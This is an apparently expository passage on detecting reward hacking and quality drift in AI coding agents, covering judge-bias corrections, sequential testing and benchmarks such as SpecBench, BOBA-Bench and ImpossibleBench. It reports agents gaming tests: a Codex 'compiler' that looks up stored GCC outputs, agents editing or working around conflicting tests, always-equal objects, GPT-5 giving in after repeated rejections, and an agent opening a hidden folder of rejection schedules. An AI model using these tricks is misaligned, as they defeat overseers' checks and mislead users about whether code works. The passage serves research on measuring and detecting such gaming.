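Two separate samples of 300 with the same shares would give about 1.9, which is a borderline result, while the other design gives clear evidence from the same number of audits.

*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) uses an exact, one-sided version of the test to check whether a language model loses accuracy when engineers make it cheaper to run. If accuracy hasn't changed, b is distributed like the number of heads in b + c tosses of a fair coin. The chance of at least 40 heads in 60 tosses is about 0.7%. The advantage over separate samples is larger when fewer results change. At 50% accuracy with 10% of results changing, Kübler and colleagues calculate that treating the two runs as independent overstates the error by a factor of about 2.2.

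Their measurements also show roughly how much noise remains in a paired comparison. Even with the model's deliberate randomness turned off, rerunning an unchanged model flipped the result on 1.3% of questions, and changing the hardware or serving software flipped up to 2.8%. The flips largely cancelled out, and the test flagged none of these runs. With about 20,000 questions, it did flag one compressed model whose accuracy had dropped by just 0.3 points. Coding agents take many more steps per task than these models did, so their results probably vary more from run to run.

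Tasks whose result never changes cost money to run and add nothing to the comparison. Kübler and colleagues therefore ran one model ten times on a 12,000-question test and dropped the questions it always got right or always got wrong. This cut the test almost in half but kept 86% of the questions whose result changed when they later compressed the model.

Repeating each task reduces the noise further. In Miller's example with 198 questions, answering each one ten times instead of once lowers the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 to 7.5 points. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that averaging over repeated runs of the 164 programming tasks in the HumanEval benchmark reduces the error of a paired comparison from 4% to between 1% and 2%.

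The problem of the denominator returns with a fixed set of tasks, because comparing only the tasks that passed both times leaves out the new passes. Suppose the two months in the main example had covered the same 1,000 tasks, the first 600 passes had stayed the same, and only 30 of the 150 new passes had been good. A comparison limited to tasks that passed both times would show no change. McNemar's test can instead compare false passes across all 1,000 tasks, since each task either produced one or didn't. Here, 120 tasks began to produce a false pass and none stopped.

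### When a model judges the quality

Human audits are slow, so many teams have a model judge do them. Its mistakes shrink the change the team is looking for. *Sensitivity* is the share of good outputs that the judge calls good, and *specificity* is the share of bad outputs that it calls bad. The judge reports as good

observed q = sensitivity × q + (1 − specificity) × (1 − q).

Subtracting this equation for one period from the same equation for the next gives

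observed change = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true change.

A judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 has a factor of 0.6, so it shrinks a true 12-point fall to 7.2 points. It would report 78.0% good outputs before the update and 70.8% after it. Detecting the smaller fall with 80% power takes about 570 judged outputs per period instead of 210, which may still be worthwhile if the judge costs little to run.

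Solving the first equation for q gives the standard correction, which epidemiologists know as the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

q = (observed q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

For the first month this is (0.78 − 0.30) / 0.60, or 80%. The team has to estimate both accuracy rates from outputs that people have labelled, so *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in those rates as well as in the observed share. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to a judge, GPT-5.4, that decided whether pairs of items from different reviews of a scientific paper were similar. The judge correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, so its factor was 0.84. To get an interval, the study drew new values for both rates and a new selection of papers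 10,000 times, applying the correction each time.

*Catching One in Five* (2026) points out that if a judge with poor recall reports no failures, the correction formula has nothing to scale up, and only human labels can bound the true rate. Dividing by a smaller factor also magnifies every error in the estimates.

The sign rule has a worse problem if the judge's accuracy differs between the two periods. Suppose the updated agent writes bad code that looks better, and the judge's specificity on it drops from 0.7 to 0.4. The judge then rates 80.4% of outputs as good after the update, up from 78.0%, although true quality has fallen by 12 points. Correcting both months with the judge's old rates increases the error, because quality then appears to rise from 80% to 84%.

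*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a reversal like this in real data. Two language models answered biology questions with known answers, and the first was 4.8 points more accurate, but one judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. A correction that used the same judge accuracy rates for both models widened that gap to 33 points, with an interval that excluded zero. The judge's factor was only 0.09 for one model and 0.38 for the other.

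Fiedler got the right sign with PPI++, which starts with the share of good outputs in a sample that people have labelled. It then adds a fraction of the difference between the judge's score on the large unlabelled batch and its score on the labelled sample. When the judge is poor, the fraction shrinks and the estimate relies mostly on the human labels. Fiedler reports that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found PPI++ more efficient than the Rogan–Gladen formula. However, PPI++ needs fresh labels for each model, and in the biology case it still overstated the lead, at about 14 points. In a code pipeline, people therefore have to label a sample of outputs after every update that might change how the judge scores them.

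### The gap with an interval

A team can track the gap and put an interval around its change instead of looking at two signs. If the gate rejects no good code, the gap equals the share of false passes, P × (1 − q), which rose from 12% to 24% in the example. With 100 audits per month, the standard error of this 12-point rise is about 4.3 points, so its 95% interval runs from roughly 4 to 20 points. The audits therefore show that false passes have increased, even though they left the fall in q in doubt.

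If q had stayed at 80%, 150 of the second month's 750 passes would still have been false. Of the 120 extra false passes, 30 therefore come from accepting more outputs at the old quality and 90 from the fall in quality. So a growing gap can mean that the pipeline is accepting more outputs of the same quality.

The gap between pass rate and quality is useful because it grows when the pass rate rises even if quality stays the same, as in Wahi's example of the judge's favourite vocabulary. Wahi suggests subtracting the initial gap, so that a gate that was always too lenient doesn't count as a new problem. The gap is only meaningful if both measures use the same scale. A reviewer's mark out of ten can't be meaningfully subtracted from a share of tests passed until someone has calibrated one against the other, and even then Wahi recommends reporting the two measures separately.

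Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, dated the start of gaming in training runs. They had a model judge score answers and added a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as praising itself. The gap between the scores with and without the bonus shows how far the model being trained has learned to earn the bonus. They placed the onset at the first training step where both the smoothed gap and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature exceeded set thresholds. Repeating this with twelve pairs of thresholds gave a range of onset steps for each run, which was narrow in one run (68 to 79) and wide in another (301 to 443).

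After the onset, the score without the bonus fell in some runs and levelled off in others, and a sign rule would miss the latter. Wang and colleagues' second condition guards against treating any growth in the gap as gaming, but it depends on knowing which shortcut to look for, which they knew because they had planted it.

### Rolling correlation and the regret gap

Sahoo and Shenk tried two other ways to combine the measures while training their legal model. One is a rolling correlation between the training reward and the true reward, which was +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none:

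rolling correlation at time t = corr(training reward, true reward) over the last 128 values.

Sahoo and Shenk expected the correlation to be near 1 for a healthy reward and to drift towards zero or below for a bad one. In their run it stayed around zero and ended at −0.020. Chance alone produces values of about ±0.09 in a window of that size, and they don't interpret the final value as a negative relationship. The near-zero correlation correctly indicated that the reward was unrelated to correctness. But the run had no healthy phase with a correlation near 1, so it can't show whether the measure would detect a change from good to bad.

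A correlation of 1 between passing and being good is an unrealistic standard for a gate that passes or fails whole outputs. In the example with 1,000 tasks, assuming every good output passes, the correlation falls from 0.78 to 0.59. If q had stayed at 80%, the correlation would still have fallen to 0.71 because the pass rate rose. A drop in the correlation is therefore poor evidence of a drop in quality.

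The other measure, the *regret gap*, compares how far each reward has moved since the start:

regret gap at time t = [rise in training reward] − α × [rise in true reward].

Both rewards are smoothed averages. The constant α converts units of true reward into units of training reward. It equals the covariance of the two rewards divided by the variance of the true reward, both calculated over the first 10% of training. If both measures are shares and α is 1, the regret gap is the growth in the ordinary gap. In the main example that would be 15 − 3, or 12 points.

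In the legal experiment, the smoothed training reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero. The regret gap rose unevenly, reached values near 2 and ended at 1.097. The gap does detect a reward that rises without any gain in quality, which the sign rule would miss. Its weak point is α, because the fit assumes that the two rewards move together early in training. But in Sahoo and Shenk's own checkpoints, the training reward rose while accuracy fell from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45, within the first 10% of training. α can then be negative, in which case a later fall in quality would lower the regret gap instead of raising it. A team could avoid this by fitting α on a period in which human audits have confirmed the quality. So far, the evidence for both measures comes from one workshop paper with one model and one training run.

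### Looking again every week

The tests above assume that a team fixes its sample in advance and checks the result once. But a pipeline produces data every day, and someone watching a dashboard will be tempted to act as soon as a result turns significant. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) calls ordinary p-values "wholly unreliable" when people use them this way. Ten tests at the 5% level, each on fresh data, have a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm.

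*Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated repeated testing in surveys where people choose between profiles. The simulated respondents chose at random, so there was no real effect. The study ran a test after every 10 respondents, from the 100th to the 2,500th. Ordinary p-values gave a false positive rate far above the nominal 5%, while a method designed for repeated testing kept the rate below 5%.

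Such methods can work like a series of bets against the claim that nothing is wrong. For example, the claim might be that at most 20% of passing outputs are bad. The auditor starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it by 1.6 after each audit that finds a false pass, and by 0.85 after each that finds good code. If exactly 20% are bad, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 1.6 + 0.8 × 0.85 = 1, so the stake doesn't grow on average. It then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however often anyone checks. The general rule is to reject the claim once the stake reaches 1/η, which keeps the chance of a false rejection to at most η. *Black-Box Auditing of Epistemic Reliability in Multi-Agent Debate Distillation* (2026) uses this rule to test whether a model has degraded.

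If the share of bad outputs has risen to 32%, as in the example, this stake reaches 20 after roughly 80 audits on average. That is far fewer than the 210 per period calculated earlier, but this test treats the old 20% as known and uses multipliers chosen to suit a rise to 32%. If the share has risen only to 25%, the stake tends to shrink, and the test will usually miss the change. More elaborate versions adjust the multipliers as evidence comes in.

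*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) also allows for uncertainty about the baseline. Its procedure sets an alarm threshold by calculating an upper confidence bound on the error rate before deployment and adding a tolerance for changes too small to matter. After each new result, it updates a lower confidence bound on the current error rate and raises an alarm if that bound exceeds the threshold. With an upper bound of 22% false passes and a tolerance of 5 points, the alarm is raised once the team can be confident that the current share is above 27%. The team sets in advance the chance of ever raising a false alarm, and the guarantee holds even if quality drifts from day to day.

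Audits don't always have to be random. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses earlier models' results to predict how a new model will do on each question, then uses those predictions to choose which questions to ask. Its intervals stay valid whenever the evaluator stops, even if the predictions are poor.

Long-running tests react slowly to late changes because they average over everything since the start. If 1,000 audits found 20% false passes and the share then jumped to 32%, the overall average would take another 1,400 audits to reach 27%. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a remedy from change-point detection, which is to start a new test at every point in time and raise an alarm when any of them does. With so many tests running, a false alarm will come sooner or later. The team then has to choose an average time between false alarms and accept the resulting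 delay in detecting real changes.

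## Experiments with a second set of tests the agent never sees

A paired comparison needs a reference measure, and for code the easiest one to repeat is a second, held-out test suite. The agent works with the visible tests, and the experimenter runs the held-out tests only on the finished program. The gap is the difference between the program's pass rates on the two suites.

Suppose the held-out tests for the `minutes` function are "3h", "45m" and "12h 30m". The lookup table passes all three visible tests and none of these, so its gap is 100 points. The version that reads only one digit of the hours fails only "12h 30m", so its gap is 33 points. Without that test it would have no gap, because the comparison detects only faults that the held-out tests cover.

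### What makes held-out tests fair

Zhao and colleagues designed SpecBench so that the held-out tests require nothing beyond what the specification and the visible tests already require, so a program can't fail them for leaving out something nobody asked for. Each task also has a reference solution that passes both suites, which proves that one program can satisfy all the tests. When the task is to write a SQL database, for example, the visible tests check operations such as joining and grouping one at a time. The held-out tests combine these operations in single queries, and the specification includes a warning that users will do the same.

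Under these conditions a perfect program has no gap, but an imperfect one can have a gap even without gaming. Suppose a program written without gaming handles each operation correctly 90% of the time, with independent mistakes. It passes about 90% of the tests that use one operation but only 0.9³, or 73%, of the tests that combine three, which is a gap of 17 points.

A reference solution that passes doesn't prove that the tests follow from the specification either. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) describes BOBA-Bench, which was built at Amazon from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. The developers' code is the reference solution, and the tests they added are the held-out tests. The tasks come in chains, with each task building on the previous one. In 14 chains, models failed a test when they started from their own earlier code but passed it when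 they started from the developers'. The test depended on details of the developers' earlier code that no specification mentioned, so Cuadron and Gupta removed those chains.

They had already tried to rule out such cases. Models from three companies checked every specification against its tests, and a specification stayed in only if all three accepted it. Two models also attempted the specifications without seeing the tests, and about 20% of those in the final benchmark were never solved by either. No people have reviewed the specifications yet. When a model judge later examined 4,787 failed requests, it attributed 795 of them (17%) to a hidden test that was stricter than the specification or contradicted it. These labels are rough, since two judges had agreed on the cause of a failure only 55% of the time in an earlier comparison. Still, a fair number of apparent false passes may come from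 faults in the reference measure.

An agent can also game the check on the reference solution. Cuadron and Gupta had GPT-5.6 repair software environments in which the developers' code failed its tests, and an automatic check accepted a repair once the code passed. The check ran inside the environment it was checking. An audit found environments that falsified test results or gave the developers' code special treatment. Cuadron and Gupta dropped all 32 suspect environments and moved the check to a separate environment.

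Finally, the agent must not know the held-out tests, which is hard to guarantee for public code. Nearly all the changes in BOBA-Bench date from before the models' training cutoffs, so the models may have seen them in training. Given the start of a developer's change, three of Anthropic's Claude models reproduced the rest almost word for word in 14% to 19% of samples. They didn't do measurably better on the projects they had memorised, but the margins of error were 12 to 18 points or more, so the comparison could have missed a real advantage.

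### Full marks on the visible tests

SpecBench has 30 tasks, from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. Zhao and colleagues gave these tasks to OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code, and OpenCode, an open-source agent that they ran with several other companies' models. Each agent worked inside AIDE, Autoresearch or Linear, the three search programs described earlier. The experiment had about 2,000 runs in all.

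Most combinations of agent and search program got nearly full marks on the visible tests, but their held-out scores varied widely. Claude Code had almost the same visible score under all three search programs, and its held-out score was 43 to 48 points lower under each. Codex had its largest gap between the two scores with Autoresearch, which keeps the version with the best visible score so far, and its best held-out score with AIDE. OpenCode had its largest gap with AIDE, so the results don't suggest that one kind of search is responsible.

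The gap grew with the size of the task. Zhao and colleagues fitted a line to the 90th percentile of the gap, the level that only one run in ten exceeds. The line rises 27 points (28 in the abstract) for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution. They report a worst-case gap of 21 points for tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points for tasks over 25,000. Length accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). Because the line describes runs with unusually large gaps, it can't predict the gap of a typical run.

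Zhao and colleagues explain the growth by the connections between features, which multiply faster than the tests of single features. Their own figures suggest how thin the visible tests become:

| Length of reference solution | Tasks | Average lines | Average visible tests | Average held-out tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10,000 lines | 9 | 5,100 | 53 | 102 |
| 10,000 to 25,000 | 13 | 13,800 | 66 | 80 |
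| Over 25,000 | 8 | 45,600 | 54 | 99 |

The small tasks have about ten visible tests per thousand lines of code, and the large ones have just over one, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a longer task from the effect of having fewer tests per line. A team that wrote tests in proportion to its code might see a much flatter line.

More searching didn't close the gap between the visible and held-out scores. For Codex and Claude Code, the typical gap started small and widened in later steps, and the worst gaps often widened too. Once the visible score has levelled off near 100%, the gap can grow only if the held-out score falls. The sign rule would miss that decline because it applies only when the pass rate rises.

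Zhao and colleagues tried the obvious remedy of showing the agent more tests. They added visible tests that combined features, starting with simple ones and then adding some about as hard as the held-out tests, and left the held-out suite unchanged. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the SQL database, rose by 25 points on the C compiler, and hardly changed on several other tasks. They conclude that extra tests help when the agent could do the work but had no signal to do it, and can widen the gap when the work is too hard. The database result calls for some caution because the task has only 15 visible and 11 held-out tests. Each held-out test is worth about nine points, so the improvement amounts to about three tests.

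### Three compilers and a database

The most blatant case in SpecBench comes from the C compiler task. A compiler translates a program's source code into instructions that a machine can run, and each test compiles a small program, runs it and compares the output. Codex ran the visible test programs through GCC, an existing compiler on the same machine, and stored what they printed in a table of 2,900 lines. In outline, its "compiler" did this:

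```python
def compile(source):
    output = stored_outputs[hash(source)]
    return assembly_that_prints(output)
```

The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a genuine 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. AIDE selected the table because it ranks versions by their visible score.

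| | Visible tests passed | Held-out tests passed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine compiler | 53% | 43% | 10 points |
| Table of stored outputs | 97% | 0% | 97 points |

The sign rule works here, since one score rises by 44 points and the other falls by 43. But it works because the search had already found a better solution than the table. If Codex had written the table first, neither score would have fallen, and only the size of the gap between them would have revealed the gaming.

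The SQL database shows a less blatant failure, which was also far more common. Agents often wrote separate code for each operation, and each piece passed its own visible test. A held-out test might then ask for something like this:

```sql
SELECT d.name, COUNT(*)
FROM employees e JOIN departments d ON e.dept_id = d.id
GROUP BY d.name
HAVING COUNT(*) > 5;
```

The query joins employees to their departments, counts the employees in each, and keeps the departments with more than five. In one such program, the grouping code couldn't find `d.name` because the joining code had no way to pass on the columns it added. That program passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the held-out ones.

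Zhao and colleagues sorted the generated programs by hand into genuine solutions, programs whose features didn't work together, programs that missed unusual cases, and deliberate exploits. Exploits were rare. The other two kinds of failure were much more common, especially among weaker models.

They also tested a compiler developed independently of their benchmark. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the 186,000-line Claude's C Compiler under continuous human supervision, using a public suite of more than 900 test programs. It passes all of them. On SpecBench, it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones, a gap of 14.5 points. The median gap for agents working under AIDE on the same task was 55 points. Nearly all the compiler's failures came from accepting invalid programs, such as those that call a function with too many arguments. The public suite contains only valid programs,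 so neither Claude nor its supervisors had a test that would have exposed this problem.

The 14.5-point gap probably understates the problem. Of the 299 held-out tests, 150 come from the public suite that guided the compiler's development, so they weren't held out for this compiler. If it passed all 150, as its record suggests, it passed 99 of the other 149, and its gap on tests that were new to it was about 31 points. The comparison also may not fully meet the first fairness condition. The C language requires a compiler to reject invalid programs, and 61 of the held-out tests check this, but the visible tests cover only features of valid programs. A compiler that translated every valid program correctly and rejected nothing would show a gap of 20 points.

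### Gaming or inability

Zhao and colleagues count the stored outputs, the disconnected database and the supervised compiler as reward hacking because all three have a gap. The stored outputs also clearly meet the narrower definition of gate gaming. The database meets it if the agent built only what the tests required, but not if the agent tried to connect the operations and failed. The code and the scores could be the same either way. Zhao and colleagues say that the agent wasn't deliberately hacking in this case.

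Scores alone aren't enough to establish intent. In the compiler case, the evidence of intent is in the code, since nobody trying to write a compiler would store the outputs of the test programs. A held-out score of zero is also suggestive, because a program with some working logic will usually pass at least one test. But a program that doesn't run at all scores zero on both the visible and held-out tests, so it has no gap. Some of the compilers in SpecBench had a gap of zero for this reason, so a small gap means little unless both scores are high.

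An experimenter can narrow the possible explanations by controlling where the shortcut appears. *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants one in the public part of a data-analysis task and leaves it out of the held-out part, so an agent that relies on it loses its advantage there. Another option is to read the code. Zhao and colleagues note that EvilGenie found that model judges detect gaming better than held-out tests do.

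### Faster code that speeds nothing up

An earlier study by the same four researchers, *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, used a version of the sign rule to label individual runs. Its agents had to improve code that already worked, so the gate was a score with no upper limit.

On Kernel-Bench, the agents sped up 43 kernels, small programs that do one calculation on a graphics processor. The public score measured the kernel's speed on its own, and the private score measured how fast a whole model trained with the new kernel. Zhao and colleagues labelled a run as reward hacking if the kernel became faster on its own but training didn't, or if the private evaluation failed. On ALE-Bench, the agents improved programs for ten scheduling, packing and similar problems. The public score used a few test cases, and the private score used the full hidden suite. Three models from Google,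 OpenAI and Anthropic took 100 steps per run, and Zhao and colleagues repeated each run three times.

By this rule, 73.8% of the Kernel-Bench runs and 46.8% of the ALE-Bench runs were reward hacking. Some surely were, since the paper mentions edits that turn off calculations needed for training or that work only for the exact data sizes in the test. But the label is broader than the sign rule, because it also applies when the private score stays the same, and it leaves no margin for measurement error. Suppose a kernel accounts for 2% of training time and a legitimate edit makes it run 1.5 times as fast. Training time falls by only 0.7%, which normal variation between runs could easily hide. When the true effect is close to zero, the measured effect will be negative about half the time. The 73.8% is therefore better read as the share of runs that made a public gain without any measurable benefit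 than as the share that cheated.

On Kernel-Bench the figure rose with the length of the search, from 26.4% at step 10 to 57.8% at step 100. Zhao and colleagues don't explain why the step-100 figure is lower than the overall rate of 73.8%. They suggest that the early steps use up most of the genuine improvements and that later steps increasingly select exploits. But the figure could also rise simply because more runs have made a public gain by step 100, since a run can receive the label only after making one. If half of all public gains were worthless at every step, and the share of runs with a public gain rose from 50% to 100%, the labelled share would double from 25% to 50% without any change in how the agents worked. Distinguishing between these explanations would require knowing what share of public gains were real at each step.

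The study also tried self-review. At certain points the model looked over the history of its edits and scores, judged whether it was exploiting the benchmark, and received any warning in its later prompts. The percentages are the shares of runs labelled as reward hacking:

| When the model reviewed its work | Kernel-Bench | ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After each step, with probability 10% | 81.6% | 39.8% |
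| After each step, with probability 15% | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After each step, with probability 20% | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each new best public score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Reviewing after each new best score gave the best result on Kernel-Bench and the worst on ALE-Bench. There is no obvious reason why a probability of 15% would work when 10% and 20% don't, so chance may explain part of the improvement. The ALE-Bench results come from only ten problems.

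### Twenty requests in a row

BOBA-Bench uses a hidden second test suite in a setting closer to everyday work. Cuadron and Gupta gave ten models 280 chains of 20 requests each. Each request starts a new conversation, and the agent works on the code left by the previous request. The agent reads the specification, runs the project's existing tests and any it writes itself, and submits when it considers the request done. A separate program then runs the hidden tests for that request and all earlier ones. The agent never learns the result, and the next request follows whether or not the tests passed.

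The gate here is the agent's own testing, and passing it barely predicted whether a submission would pass the hidden tests. The agents ran tests before 97% of submissions. Of the submissions that followed a passing run, 8.3% failed the hidden tests, compared with 8.6% of all submissions. Cuadron and Gupta attribute this to the agents testing what they had written rather than what the request had asked for.

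| | Average of ten models | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Requests completed within the chains | 74% | 66–84% |
| Chains whose final code passes every hidden test | 51% | 39–67% |
| Chains with no failure at any request | 40% | 28–56% |

The abstract contrasts the 51% with a success rate of 95% on requests "taken one at a time". The 95% appears to come from requests that started from verified code, on which the models' success rates averaged about 94%. Those trials left out the projects on which a model never produced a verified starting point of its own (between 40 and 64 of the 140), so they probably favour easier work. Even if the work were equally hard, an agent that gets each request right 95% of the time would have only a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of getting 20 right in a row. Similarly, Cuadron and Gupta report that a constant failure rate per request predicts the share of chains without any failure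 to within three points for every model.

Cuadron and Gupta tested whether an unnoticed miss makes the next request harder by comparing how often requests failed after a success and after a miss. But requests that follow a miss may be harder anyway, so they also had three of the models attempt those same requests starting from the developers' correct code.

| Share of requests that failed | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Kimi K3 |
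|---|---|---|---|
| After a request that passed | 3.8% | 4.3% | 9.6% |
| After an unnoticed miss | 21.8% | 28.5% | 25.0% |
| The same requests, from the developers' code | 13.1% | 13.5% | 5.6% |

The fair comparison is between the last two rows. The broken code added about 9 points for Fable 5, 15 for Astra and 19 for Kimi K3, though the interval for Fable 5 includes zero. So an unnoticed miss does damage, but for two of the three models harder requests explain much of the apparent effect. Most misses also stayed in the code, since only 27% of the tests that failed at some point in a chain ever passed again.

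In 38.5% of first failures, the code passed all the tests for the new request and broke only earlier behaviour. In one chain, GPT-5.6 added three commands that a programmer could use on their own. The next request was for a way to combine them. GPT-5.6 read the project's history, concluded that such recent code had no established behaviour to preserve, and rewrote the commands so that two of them no longer worked separately. This change would have passed a held-out suite that tested only the new request.

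None of this requires cheating. Cuadron and Gupta searched the records of more than 26,000 attempts from a related set of runs for signs that an agent had defeated the hidden tests, and confirmed no cases. But they acknowledge that passing the tests doesn't make code readable or ready for production, or prove that it does what a user wanted. An agent could have a gap of zero even if it completed a chain with code that nobody could maintain.

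### What one message from outside can do

Cuadron and Gupta then gave the agent one round of repairs whenever a hidden test failed after any request except the last. They told it that verification had failed, but not where. Average chain completion rose from 51% to 59%, with individual models gaining 1 to 22 points. But the repairs also increased the share of chains in which an agent broke something that had worked, by 3 to 9 points. In a separate test with two models, naming the failing tests raised the share of misses repaired in one round from about 30% to 46%.

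Feedback helped even when it was sometimes wrong. GPT-5.6 completed 44 of 100 chains without feedback and 60 with accurate feedback. It still completed 58 when the feedback wrongly rejected one in ten correct submissions, but only 47 when it wrongly rejected half of them. In a first version of this experiment, the agents could read the folder containing the schedule of false rejections, and GPT-5.6 opened files there in 13 to 19 of every 100 attempts. Cuadron and Gupta reran the experiment with the folder inaccessible to the agents.

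Once the agent receives feedback from the hidden tests, they are no longer purely a reference measure, because the agent works until they stop reporting failures. The 59% is therefore a score on tests that helped shape the code. One yes-or-no answer per request reveals little about the tests, but a team that did this for months would need a third suite to measure quality.

### Agents reviewing finished work

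If hidden tests aren't available, another agent could review each submission. Cuadron and Gupta tested this too, and report that agents were right 53% of the time about whether an implementation was correct. Guessing would give 50%, because half the implementations were correct. The set contained 109 wrong implementations from each of ten models, each paired with a correct one that the same model had written for the same request in another attempt. Every model reviewed all 2,180 implementations without knowing which model had written them, and could write and run tests.

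The published error rates reproduce the figure. Averaging the share of wrong code caught and the share of correct code accepted across all ten reviewers gives 53% if reviews that ended without a decision don't count as errors, and 52% if they do. Seven of the ten models accepted between 77% and 95% of the wrong implementations and rejected few of the correct ones. OpenAI's three models were much stricter, but they also rejected 41% to 58% of the correct implementations. They accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong implementations, but only 37% to 52% of other models'.

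The pairing makes the task harder than ordinary review because the set includes only requests that the same model had both failed and passed, which excludes those it always got wrong. If a specification had two reasonable readings and a hidden test enforced one of them, a reviewer also couldn't know which.

A balanced set is the right way to test whether reviewers can tell good code from bad, but the 53% doesn't predict their accuracy in a pipeline. With 86 bad submissions in every 1,000, roughly the rate in the chains, a reviewer that accepted everything would be right 91% of the time without catching any bad code. The best reviewer, Claude Opus 5.5, rejected 23% of wrong implementations and 7.8% of correct ones. At those rates it would catch 20 of the 86 bad submissions and reject 71 good ones, so about four in five of its rejections would be mistakes.

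The consequences are worse for a detector based on paired deltas, because a judge's errors shrink any change in quality that it measures. The measured change was 0.15 times the true change for Opus 5.5 and less than 0.1 times for the other nine judges. If the share of good code fell by 12 points, Opus 5.5's judgments would show a fall of less than 2 points.

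## Experiments that change the task or close off the shortcuts

Held-out scores alone can't separate gaming from inability, so an experimenter can try to rule out some explanations by changing one feature of the task and rerunning the agent. If the tests require a wrong answer, a pass can't come from honest work. If an agent solves fewer tasks once it can no longer look up the answers, the drop roughly measures how much looking them up had raised its score. Both conclusions hold only if nothing else important changed at the same time, which is hard to arrange.

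### Tests that require a wrong answer

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, took programming tasks from two existing benchmarks and altered the tests to contradict the task descriptions. They made two versions of each task. For the `minutes` function, these might look as follows:

```python
# one-off version: one expected value is wrong
assert minutes("2h 15m") == 135
assert minutes("1h 05m") == 66

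# conflicting version: a wrong test joins the right one
assert minutes("1h 05m") == 65
assert minutes("1h 05m") == 66
```

The agents could read and edit the tests. Their instructions were to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. An agent that obeys will pass none of the tasks, so Zhong and colleagues call the share of tasks an agent passes its cheating rate.

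*ImpossibleBench* took 103 hard programming puzzles from LiveCodeBench and 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real issues from open-source projects. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the altered tests. For the SWE-bench tasks, Zhong and colleagues ran each altered suite on the developers' own fix and on the unchanged code, and dropped the alteration if either passed. This removed 8.8% of the one-off alterations and 3.4% of the conflicting ones. LiveCodeBench has no standard solutions, so its tasks didn't go through this check.

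The check doesn't prove that every correct program fails, because the developers' fix is only one of many correct programs. A variant of the experiment that hid the tests from the agents gives better evidence. Their pass rate dropped to nearly zero, so honest solutions almost never pass an altered test by accident.

With the tests visible, GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks, and four other models that the paper highlights passed between 39% and 70%. On the conflicting version, GPT-5 passed 54%, Claude Opus 4.1 50% and o3 49%. Pass rates were much lower on the puzzles, and GPT-5 passed three of the 103 one-off puzzles (2.9%).

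Some of the cases counted in the one-off rate may have been in good faith. Bug reports leave details open, and an agent might take an altered test as a sign of what the project's maintainers want. In one task, Claude Opus 4.1 had to replace deprecated option names in Django, a framework for building websites. It first wrote code that gave the new name priority, saw the altered test fail, and reversed the order, citing "backward compatibility". Zhong and colleagues couldn't tell whether this was an excuse or a misunderstanding.

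Conflicting tests rule out that reading, since no sensible function returns two different outputs for the same input. But they are harder to pass, because an agent has to edit the tests or write code that works around them, such as a function that counts its calls and changes its answer the second time. Some agents may try this and fail, so the pass rate on conflicting tests may understate how often agents try to cheat.

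Models differed more in their methods of cheating than in how often they cheated. Zhong and colleagues had Claude Opus 4 sort the passing runs on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks. Claude models and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder had edited the tests in more than 79% of their passing runs. GPT-5 and o3 also wrote code for specific test inputs, made objects that equal whatever the test compares them with, and stored information between calls. Each method accounted for more than 14% of their passes.

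### Instructions, access and repeated rejection

The cheating rate depends heavily on the prompt. On the conflicting puzzles, a strict prompt cut GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1%, and o3's from over 85% to 33%. The prompts made no significant difference to scores on the original, solvable puzzles. The loosest prompt told agents to follow the description and also to pass all the tests, so an agent that passed obeyed one instruction and broke the other. But the instruction to pass the tests doesn't explain the cheating, because both models still cheated on more than 85% of the conflicting puzzles when Zhong and colleagues removed it.

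Prompt wording mattered less on the SWE-bench tasks. Switching from the strict prompt to a looser one raised GPT-5's rate from 54% to 66% and Opus 4.1's from 50% to 55%.

The number of attempts also had an influence. An agent could submit up to ten times and received a report of the failing tests each time. One that correctly refused to satisfy a wrong test was therefore told that its work had failed and had to keep trying. In one run, GPT-5 recognised that two tests contradicted each other, said it wouldn't modify them and submitted a correct solution. After five rejections, it wrote a class whose objects equal any text, and passed the tests.

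Averaged over all models, allowing several submissions raised the cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 33% to 38% and the pass rate on the original tasks from 80% to 83%. Most of the cheating therefore occurred even when only one submission was allowed, although agents with tools could run the tests themselves before submitting.

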